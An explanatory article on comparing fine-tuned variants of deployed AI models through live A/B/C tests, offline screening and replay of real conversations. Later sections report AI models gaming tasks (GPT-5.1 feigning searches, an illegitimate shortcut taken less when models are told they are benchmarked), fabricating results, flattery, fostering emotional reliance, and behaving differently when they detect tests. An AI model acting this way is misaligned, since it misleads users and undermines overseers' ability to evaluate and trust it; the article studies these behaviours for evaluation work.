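# Comparing Fine-Tuned Variants of a Deployed AI Model in A/B/C Tests for Safety and Quality

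## How deployed models are updated and what an A/B/C test is

An A/B/C test of an AI model is a randomised experiment on real users. The developer randomly assigns a share of its users to three groups, serves each group a different version of the model over the same days, and compares the outcomes. One version is the control, which is the model now in production. The other two are variants, which are candidate versions from different fine-tuning runs, training recipes or saved states of the model. An A/B test has a control and only one variant. Both are live tests, unlike offline evaluation, which measures a variant without serving it to users.

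Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use live tests because they update their models often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made the model too eager to please. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each update, the company has to decide which candidate, if any, should replace the current model.

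### Fine-tuning and why it yields many variants

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned general patterns from a very large body of text. It usually starts with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people or other models wrote. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A reward signal can be a check that an answer is correct, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or the output of a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. OpenAI combines signals about correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses, among others, and the weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

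Changing any of this produces a somewhat different model. At Meta, Nie and colleagues mixed six kinds of data for the supervised stage, including selected responses to recent user traffic, safety data and examples aimed at known failures. They then trained briefly on preference pairs to quickly fix urgent safety and style problems, and finished with reinforcement learning. Partway through the project, they switched to a newer reinforcement learning method because it did better in A/B tests. The team could therefore change the data mix, the reward model, the order of stages and the training algorithm, and could test a promising new recipe on its own.

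Even a single training run produces many candidates, because developers save the model at intervals. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and later checkpoints are not always better. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), which covers the model that suggests edits as programmers type, reports examining a checkpoint every 100 training steps.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in a single updated model. The combined model is a new variant. Good results for each adjustment on its own are a reason to expect the combined model to do well, but its performance is unknown until it is tested.

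### Random assignment

*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) advises running control and treatment at the same time, with a fixed percentage of users in each throughout, so that outside events affect both equally. If a developer instead released the new version to everybody and compared this week with last week, other changes between the weeks could affect the results, such as the start of a school holiday, a news story that prompts unusual questions, or a redesign of the app.

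Letting users choose a version would not work either, because people who volunteer for a new chatbot probably use the product differently to begin with. Someone comparing them with everyone else could wrongly attribute the effects of that difference to the new version. Microsoft found a similarly misleading pattern in Office 365. Subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less often.

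Random assignment removes this problem because nothing about a user influences which version that user gets. With enough users, the groups, or arms, resemble each other in age, habits, language and even traits nobody recorded. Any remaining difference in outcomes comes from the model or from chance. In practice, the software usually computes the assignment from a scrambled form of the user's account number, so the same person gets the same version on every visit. Meta's *A/B testing Llama in production*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Llama models, recommends this method.

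### A small worked example

Suppose a developer gives each of three versions of a chatbot to 10,000 users for a week and counts how many users click thumbs-down at least once.

| Arm | Users who clicked thumbs-down | Share | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (control) | 500 | 5.0% | – | – |
| B (variant) | 430 | 4.3% | −0.7 (−1.28 to −0.12) | 0.019 |
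| C (variant) | 480 | 4.8% | −0.2 (−0.80 to +0.40) | 0.51 |

Both variants drew fewer complaints than the control. But the three counts would have differed a little even if all three arms had received the same model, because some arms would happen to contain more people who often click thumbs-down. Statistics are used to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

The standard error measures how much the difference between two arms would typically vary if the experiment were repeated. For shares it is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), where p is the share and n the number of users in each arm. For A and B it is 0.30 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so for variant B it runs from −1.28 to −0.12 percentage points. If the developer ran many valid experiments and computed an interval this way each time,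 about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the intervals over many experiments, not any single one. For a single interval, they suggest the more modest reading that, given the assumptions of the analysis, the data are more compatible with differences inside it than outside it.

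The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions did not differ at all. If variant B drew thumbs-down clicks from the same share of users as the control, a gap of 0.7 points or more in either direction would turn up in about 2 experiments out of 100. By convention, many teams call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below 0.05, a cut-off they should fix before the test. Variant B's result meets this cut-off, but variant C's does not.

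Meta's guide explains a p-value below 0.05 as a less than 5% probability that the result is due to luck. This is a common mistake, and one of the misreadings that Greenland and colleagues list. The calculation assumes that only luck is at work, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. The probability that B is truly better also depends on how often changes of this kind help, which the p-value does not measure. Training does not seem to prevent these misreadings. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including professional statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group.

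A developer could also wrongly conclude that variant C performs the same as the control. Its interval runs from a useful improvement of 0.80 points to a worsening of 0.40, so the test doesn't show whether C is better or worse than the control. The test also hasn't shown that B beats C. The gap between them is 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.08 to +0.08, which includes zero. A developer who reads only the "significant" and "not significant" labels would miss that C might be just as good as B.

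More users would narrow these intervals. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If C truly lowers the share from 5.0% to 4.8%, a test with 10,000 users per arm has about a 10% chance of reaching significance. To reach the conventional 80%, the developer would need around 180,000 users per arm, or about 14,000 if the true effect were 0.7 points, the difference observed for B. The number of users needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect a team wants to detect quadruples the users it needs. Power also depends on the metric. Kohavi and Longbotham note that 100,000 users over two weeks may be enough to detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another.

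### Target metrics and guardrail metrics

Developers can record dozens of outcomes, including thumbs-down clicks, and a variant that improves one may worsen another. Teams therefore distinguish target metrics, which the new variant is meant to improve, from guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen by more than a stated amount. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give an example from Spotify in which the target is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, in case the extra music merely displaces podcasts. For a language model, Meta's guide proposes a helpfulness score as a target and the rate of harmful responses as a guardrail.

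GitHub Copilot's recent experiments follow this pattern. The developers chose their target metrics beforehand, drew a small random fraction of eligible users, split them equally between the versions, and ran most tests for at least seven days. In the first phase, they wanted one model to do the work of two, with faster suggestions and shorter outputs. As guardrails, they tracked how often programmers accepted, dismissed or ignored suggestions. The time before a suggestion appeared fell by 6.77% and the length of outputs fell by 58.93%, with no statistically significant regression in the guardrails.

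A small or short test will often fail to find a significant regression because it lacks power. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* cautions that a lack of significance does not establish equivalence, so the team also looked at the width of the confidence intervals and delayed release when results were too uncertain to rule out a regression. Schultzberg and colleagues at Spotify address the same problem by using a non-inferiority test for guardrails. The test assumes that the change has made the metric worse by at least a margin fixed in advance, and the change passes only if the data rule that out.

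If thumbs-down clicks were a guardrail in the worked example, variant C would pass a rule that requires only no significant regression. It would fail a rule that requires the whole 95% interval to stay below a worsening of 0.3 points, because the interval reaches 0.4. The stricter rule seems the better default for a safety metric, since under the looser one a variant can pass because the test was too small to detect a regression.

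### The checks OpenAI described in May 2025

Live tests come late in the process, after cheaper checks that expose no users to a bad variant. OpenAI described its sequence for ChatGPT, which has four kinds of check.

Offline evaluations run each candidate model on the same fixed datasets, covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, so comparisons are clean and repeatable. But these evaluations can reveal a problem only if someone has written a test for it, and their prompts may not resemble what users type. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that cut false alarms about leaked passwords and keys by 95% on an offline dataset. The engineers treated this result as grounds for starting online experiments, not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

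Expert spot checks are less formal. Experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether its replies seem helpful, respectful and in line with the company's published principles. They can notice odd behavior that no dataset covers. But a few people hold relatively few conversations, and their impressions are hard to compare with numerical results.

In May 2025, the safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch focused mainly on direct harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. The company also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For its most capable models, it added checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also evaluated hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop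 a release. A model could therefore pass the blocking tests even if it treated well-meaning users badly.

The last step was an A/B test on a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. The prompts in such a test are real and come from people with their own reasons for asking. But these aggregate figures reflect only what users do and like, so a reply that pleases someone and misleads them counts in the variant's favour.

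### From web pages to language models

Medicine used randomised trials long before chatbots existed, and web companies later adopted them on a huge scale. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on online experiments, describes how an employee at Microsoft's search engine Bing suggested longer ad headlines in 2012. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months before a developer tested it on a random share of users. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. But only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve. The main argument for testing is that experts are poor at guessing which ideas will work.

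Anyone can inspect a longer headline before the test begins, but fine-tuning can change a model's replies to any prompt, including prompts that no one at the company has tried. Early work on training from human feedback therefore had to find other ways to compare models. The best-documented early example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Anthropic trained its assistants before it had a public chatbot. For about five weeks, the researchers trained a new model roughly every week on fresh human judgements, then used it to collect the next batch. They often deployed several models and checkpoints at once, partly to compare them and partly because a single heavily trained model tends to give less varied replies.

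The judges were paid crowdworkers. At each turn of a conversation, a worker saw two replies, which could come from different models, and picked the better one. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Direct comparison is an efficient way to rank models, but this setup differs from a live test because the workers were following instructions about what to value and had no problem of their own to solve. The workers also agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

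Nie and colleagues used both approaches in their work on social chat at Meta. For the first seven versions of their model, they relied mainly on offline evaluation, including human raters who compared replies side by side. After the public launch in July 2024, they A/B tested each new version for seven days against the model then in service, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm.

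## Screening variants before users see them

Training produces far more candidates than a developer can put into live tests. For example, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that in the project's first phase, the developers did 15 supervised training runs and 173 reinforcement learning runs, each with its own series of checkpoints, and put 14 candidates into live tests. In the second phase, when they also trained the model to complete code at the cursor, they did 35 reinforcement learning runs and put 10 candidates into live tests.

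The rest of the selection was based on offline evaluation and internal use. If a bad variant passes these checks, the live test may still reveal the problem, though some users will be worse off for it. Nobody finds out when the checks wrongly reject a good variant, because it never reaches the live test.

### From checkpoints to test arms at GitHub Copilot

By late in the first phase, the Copilot team had settled on a sequence that starts with the least demanding check. The team tests the checkpoint from every 100th training step on just 19 cases, drawn from failures that staff had noticed while using earlier versions. A separate language model compares the checkpoint's suggestion in each case with examples of what the team does and doesn't want, and marks it as a pass or a fail. If the checkpoint at step 400 does well, the team may then test every tenth step from 350 to 450.

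The finer search was added because scores varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. In the two runs that produced the released models, the lowest score was 14 passes out of 19, and other runs varied more and scored lower on average. Some of this variation must be luck, because the test has only 19 cases. A checkpoint with a 90% chance of passing each case independently would pass all 19 about one time in seven, and would pass 16 or fewer about three times in ten. But both of those runs also had several consecutive checkpoints that each passed at least 18 cases, which is harder to explain by luck than a single high score.

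Checkpoints that do well go on to four larger benchmarks:

- Simulation Tests replay recorded coding sessions and score the suggestions against ones that people have labelled good, acceptable or bad. Some cases test whether the model avoids an unwanted suggestion.
- Augmented HumanEval removes a piece of a working program, asks the model to fill the gap, and runs the result to see whether it works.
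- Output View Kind counts what sorts of suggestion the model makes and how often it makes none. It doesn't grade quality.
- Pseudo-Online Evaluation uses recorded situations in which programmers accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion, or in which that model suggested nothing. A language model judges the new suggestion in light of what happened then.

The team picks a smaller group of models based on the combined scores, and staff use them in their own work before any goes into a live test.

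One first-phase candidate passed the benchmarks and finished its live test with no significant regression in any guardrail, but staff who kept using it internally noticed that it often wrote the right code in the wrong place. For example, when a password field belonged right after an email field, the model might put it before the email field or one field too late. The live metrics count acceptances and dismissals, and a programmer may well accept a suggestion that is one line off and then move it by hand. The team added training examples aimed at this fault, trained the model further, and created the 19-case set to test later checkpoints for the fault at the start.

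Staff impressions are weak evidence that a model has no faults. During an internal test of the second-phase model, the team surveyed about 200 of the heaviest users, and 25 replied. Of those, 22 noticed no change in quality, 3 saw an improvement and none saw a decline. They knew they were in an experiment, and they were comparing the model with their memory of earlier weeks. Even if they had been a random sample, 25 replies with no complaints would be consistent with a decline for up to 11% of users.

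Screening also can't find a good checkpoint if training never produced one. Every second-phase checkpoint the team evaluated failed the same case, in which the model duplicates existing code. The team judged that this would have limited practical impact and went ahead with a model that passed 18 of the 19 cases. When no candidate is acceptable at some stage, the team goes back to an earlier stage, which can mean changing the data or the training.

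### How well the offline scores tracked live results

The team started live tests of 24 candidates and completed 20. It stopped the other four early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions. It then used rank correlations to check whether candidates with better offline scores had also done better with users. A rank correlation runs from −1 (the two rankings are exactly opposite) to +1 (they match).

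| Offline score | Live metric | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total score | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line gaps | Characters kept after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
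| 19-case set | Accepted suggestions | – | 0.07 |

None of these associations was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of pairs tested. In one of the strongest, candidates with higher totals on Simulation Tests drew more dismissals, the opposite of what a useful test would show. This is probably because models that make more suggestions get higher totals and also give users more to dismiss. Pseudo-Online Evaluation did best, since a better ratio went with fewer dismissals in both phases. But the 95% interval for its first-phase correlation is wide, from −0.95 to −0.09, and the second-phase interval includes zero.

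This is too little data to show that the offline scores are useless. Each correlation rests on at most 10 experiments, and a rank correlation across 10 has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, even without a correction. The experiments also differed in their controls and in the editor's settings. And most of the worst checkpoints never reached a live test, which tends to weaken the correlation among the checkpoints that did, just as entrance exam scores predict grades poorly among admitted students.

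Still, if two checkpoints pass screening, a developer would have little reason to prefer the one with the higher offline score. The Copilot results support using the benchmarks to reject checkpoints with known faults, then using a live test to choose among the rest.

### Safety scores vary between runs of the same recipe

Repeating a training run can also change a model's score on a safety benchmark. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on general question-and-answer data with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved each model after every pass through the data, which gave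 150 checkpoints across the whole study. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each model fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, the same recipe scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. A team that trained one model on each of two datasets and found this gap could easily conclude that one dataset was safer, even though the seed alone can produce a gap that large.

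Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model five times, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. They generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Given the same request to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned model rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another.

These results come from small models on one benchmark, and the swings may differ in size in a large commercial model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, its harmfulness score fell, probably because OpenAI applies extra safeguards there. But the reason for repeating runs applies to models of any size. A developer needs several training runs to tell whether a new recipe is safer, because the result of a single run depends on the random seed as well as the recipe. If the question is whether a particular variant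 is safe enough, the developer can test just that variant several times, since users will get those exact weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the retrained model needs a new safety score.

### Replaying real conversations

Most safety benchmarks consist of prompts that someone wrote or selected because they were likely to cause trouble. They can show that a variant misbehaves under pressure, but they can't show how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. In replay, the developer instead gives the variant the opening of a recorded conversation and grades the reply it writes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in 2026. Their method has five steps:

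1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
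5. If the company releases the model, apply the same grading to real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step makes replay unusual among safety evaluations, because the developer finds out how wrong it was.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are less informative about those cases.

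For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" evaluations, made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the misses by the challenging prompts were for extremist content, where none of the models had failed on any prompt, so the evaluation could not detect a change.

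Replay had no such advantage when the changes were small. In those 14 cases, it was right 8 times and the challenging prompts were right 9 times. Over all 27 cases, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so the 92% overstates how reliable any one prediction is.

The forecasts of actual rates were often usable. According to OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be about 7 or 15.

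Replay sometimes also finds problems that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, which the researchers call calculator hacking. When they later audited a replay of GPT-5.1, the audit detected this habit. But this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

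### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had also committed in advance to comparing replay with a harder baseline, which assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the baseline's (p = 0.66). Many of the real rates had hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was a good guess. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

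This failure matters less when choosing between variants, because assuming no change gives every variant the same forecast as the control and so can't help pick one. But the result shows that errors in replay can be as large as the real difference between two successive releases, and variants of the same model will often differ by less than that.

Replay's largest error was in calculator hacking. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so replay predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled.

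An error like this can come from the environment or from the conversation openings (prefixes). The environment is everything around the model when it replies, including the software that runs it and the tools it can call. If the replayed model has a broken search tool, or none, it may never show a behavior that it shows in the real product. The prefixes can cause errors because they come from conversations with the old model. People may ask a more capable model for different things, and the new model reads the old model's replies as part of the conversation history.

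The researchers separated the two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations, so that any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate came from the environment. They then compared this with a replay of GPT-5.4 in the same environment on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the replays through different software from the live product, which they have since changed.

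Variants that use tools are harder to screen, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. It showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

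A developer with several variants can reduce the effect of both kinds of error by replaying the control as well. Comparing a variant's replayed rate with the control's real rate would wrongly count any flaw in the replay as a difference between the models. If the developer replays both, a flaw that affects them equally cancels out. A flaw won't cancel out if it hides a behaviour that only one of them has, as a missing tool might.

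Replay also regenerates only one reply per conversation. A variant that flatters users slightly more at every turn might lead them over an hour into a conversation they would never have had with the old model. Replay can't reproduce this because the old model wrote all the earlier turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But the behaviours they underestimated included encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance on the model, which they put at 10.6 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 32.1. This behaviour is among the most likely to build up over a conversation, though the underestimate could have other causes.

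Finally, replay can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. For rare and severe harms, developers still need red teaming and deliberately difficult prompts.

### Comparing variants on the same prompts

In a live test, each arm contains different users with different questions. Offline, a developer can run a paired comparison by giving every variant the same conversation openings. Every variant then receives the openings that tend to draw a harmful reply from any model, so none looks worse just because its sample happened to include them.

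Suppose a developer replays 10,000 openings through the control and one variant, and a grader marks each reply as acceptable or harmful.

| | Variant acceptable | Variant harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Control acceptable** | 9,835 | 65 |
| **Control harmful** | 40 | 60 |

The control gave 100 harmful replies (1.00%) and the variant gave 125 (1.25%). McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, excludes the 9,895 openings on which the two models agreed, since these favour neither, and uses only the 105 on which they differed. If the models were equally safe, each would be the harmful one in about half of these. Instead, the variant was the harmful one in 65 and the control in 40. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total, (65 − 40)² / (65 + 40) = 5.95, which gives a p-value of 0.015.

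If the developer had used a separate set of 10,000 openings for each model and got the same two rates, the p-value would have been 0.09. The difference would still have been 0.25 percentage points, but its standard error would have been 0.15 points, compared with 0.10 for shared openings. To match the precision of the paired comparison, the developer would need more than twice as many openings per model.

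The gain from pairing depends on how often the models fail on the same openings. If they had shared only 10 harmful replies instead of 60, with the same totals, they would have differed on 205 openings and the p-value would have been 0.08, hardly better than without pairing. Variants of the same model probably share many of their failures, so pairing should usually help. Some of the disagreement will be due to chance in how a model picks its words, since even two replays of the same variant would differ on some openings. These chance differences add noise but tend to split evenly between the variants. The developer can reduce the noise by generating several replies per opening and comparing the averages. It should also avoid taking many openings from one user, because the test treats openings as independent.

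The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 92% against 54%. Both methods made predictions for the same 13 cases. They agreed on 8, and replay was right on the other 5. Counts this small call for calculating the probability directly: if the methods were equally good, all 5 would favour the same one about 6% of the time. Three of the 5 concern extremist content and the other 2 concern help with violent crime, so they are hardly independent. The result is encouraging for replay, but we would need more releases to establish the size of its advantage.

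Pairing makes a comparison more precise but doesn't make the test more realistic. If the openings are out of date or the tools behave oddly, a paired test will give a precise estimate of the wrong difference.

### When models recognise the test

Offline results also depend on a variant behaving in tests as it would with users, and models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 99–100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classed 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so by this measure replay was about as realistic as actual use, at least for chat.

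For agents that use tools, a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look planted. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, models can also recognize simulations built from real conversations if the imitated tools contradict themselves.

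A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to a warning they came across during a long task, both in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases, against 5–24% of real ones.

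A model's success seemed to depend on what it inferred the test was for. When it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for one of them. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference on its own. Naming the right purpose raised scores strongly, however, and naming the wrong one lowered them strongly. Test and real cases were only approximately matched, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

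A bias like this does little harm to a comparison if it affects every variant equally. OpenAI notes that models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. But fine-tuning can change how a model reacts to being tested, which may make the ranking less accurate.

Telling models that they are being tested can change how they compare. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%, so the gap doubled from 23 percentage points to 46. peralice calls the results very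 tentative, and they come from a single task, but a developer could easily run the same check on its own variants. If telling the variants that they are being tested changes the differences between them, the developer should not rely on the offline ranking.

Graders may also find it harder to see what a variant is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Replay is vulnerable to this because some of its graders rely on the model's written reasoning. For instance, OpenAI's category for fabricated facts counts a false statement only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false.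 A variant that wrote down less of its reasoning would score better on this measure without being more honest.

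## Dividing live traffic among several variants

Once a few variants have passed screening, the developer has to decide which users get which variant and what else must stay the same during the test. If the arms differ in anything besides the model, adding users won't fix the problem, because a larger test only measures the combined effect more precisely.

### Assigning messages, conversations or users

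The developer can choose a version at random for each message, each conversation or each user.

Randomly choosing a version for each message shows only which version writes the better next reply, given the conversation so far. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proposes this approach for studying a particular kind of message, such as an uncivil one. The estimate applies only to the conversation histories at which the random choice was made. In a chatbot test, those histories would mix replies from several versions, whereas after release one version writes every reply. Like replay, such a test would miss flattery that builds up over many turns, because replies from the control would keep interrupting it.

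Assigning variants by conversation avoids this, as long as one conversation doesn't affect the next. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of a software agent (a program that carries out coding tasks) in which each new conversation got a random version and kept it if the user returned to that conversation, so one person could try several versions. This method seems reasonable when people bring the agent separate tasks.

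Switching users between variants works less well when the chatbot has a memory. Suppose variant B tells someone that their business plan is brilliant, and the memory stores this. The next day the control may treat the plan as a proven success, and the test will count the resulting bad advice against the control. Users may also bring trust they developed under one variant to the next. Such carry-over often makes variants look more alike than they are.

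Assigning each user to one version for the whole test keeps most of these effects inside one arm. But users in every arm start with memories that the old model helped create, so a short test may understate how different a variant will seem after months of use.

Assigning by user also leaves fewer independent data points, since one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If 10,000 users have 20 conversations each, and the correlation between two conversations by the same user is 0.1, the 200,000 conversations carry about as much information as 200,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or 69,000, independent ones. An analysis that treats all 200,000 as independent produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. The Copilot team avoids this mistake by averaging most of its metrics per user before comparing the arms.

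Sometimes even a user is too small a unit of assignment. If colleagues share a workspace and read each other's conversations with the model, the developer should assign the whole workspace to one version.

### Running variants together against one control

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares each candidate with the production system at the time, on a fresh sample of users. This shows whether a candidate beat production, but it doesn't directly compare the candidates, because they ran at different times. A candidate that raised accepted suggestions by 3% in August isn't necessarily better than one that raised them by 1% in June, since its control may have been weaker. For similar reasons, the team didn't multiply the gains from its two phases into a total.

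Separate tests also compare variants less precisely. If every arm has n users and the outcome has variance σ², the estimated difference between two variants in the same test has variance 2σ²/n. If each variant has its own test and its own control, the developer has to subtract one variant's difference from its control from the other's, and the variance doubles to 4σ²/n.

The Copilot team ran one test with three variants and a shared reference. The reference had three new features in the editor software, and each variant lacked a different one. Accepted suggestions fell by 10.22% without the feature that shows the start of a suggestion as soon as it arrives, and by 7.87% when the team restored an older method of speeding up the model's output. Removing a new way of displaying edits made no significant difference. Because all four arms ran at the same time, the team could compare these effects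 directly.

If a shared control group happens to contain unusually satisfied users, every variant will look worse. With arms of equal size, the estimated effects of any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, so three good results against one control are weaker evidence than three from separate tests.

Another option is a switchback test, in which all users get one version for a period and then switch to another. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* that effects carry over from one period to the next, and that using short periods requires a lot of traffic. A worse drawback for safety is that the design exposes every user in the test to an unproven model.

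### How much traffic the control should get

The data from a shared control enter every comparison, so the control should be larger than any single variant. Let N be the number of users in the test, k the number of variants and c the control's share. Each variant then gets a share of (1 − c)/k. If the outcome has the same variance σ² in every arm, the estimated difference between a variant and the control has variance

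σ²/N × [1/c + k/(1 − c)].

Raising c shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel, at 1/c² = k/(1 − c)². Taking square roots gives (1 − c)/c = √k, and so

c = 1/(1 + √k).

With k variants and one control, each variant gets 1/(√k(1 + √k)) of the traffic, so the control gets √k times as many users as each variant. Chandereng, Wei and Chappell (2018), in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials*, derive the same rule for drug trials that compare several doses with one control, and give a formula for the gain over an equal split.

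| Variants | Control's share | Each variant's share | Users saved compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 36.6% | 21.1% | 7% |
| 5 | 30.9% | 13.8% | 13% |

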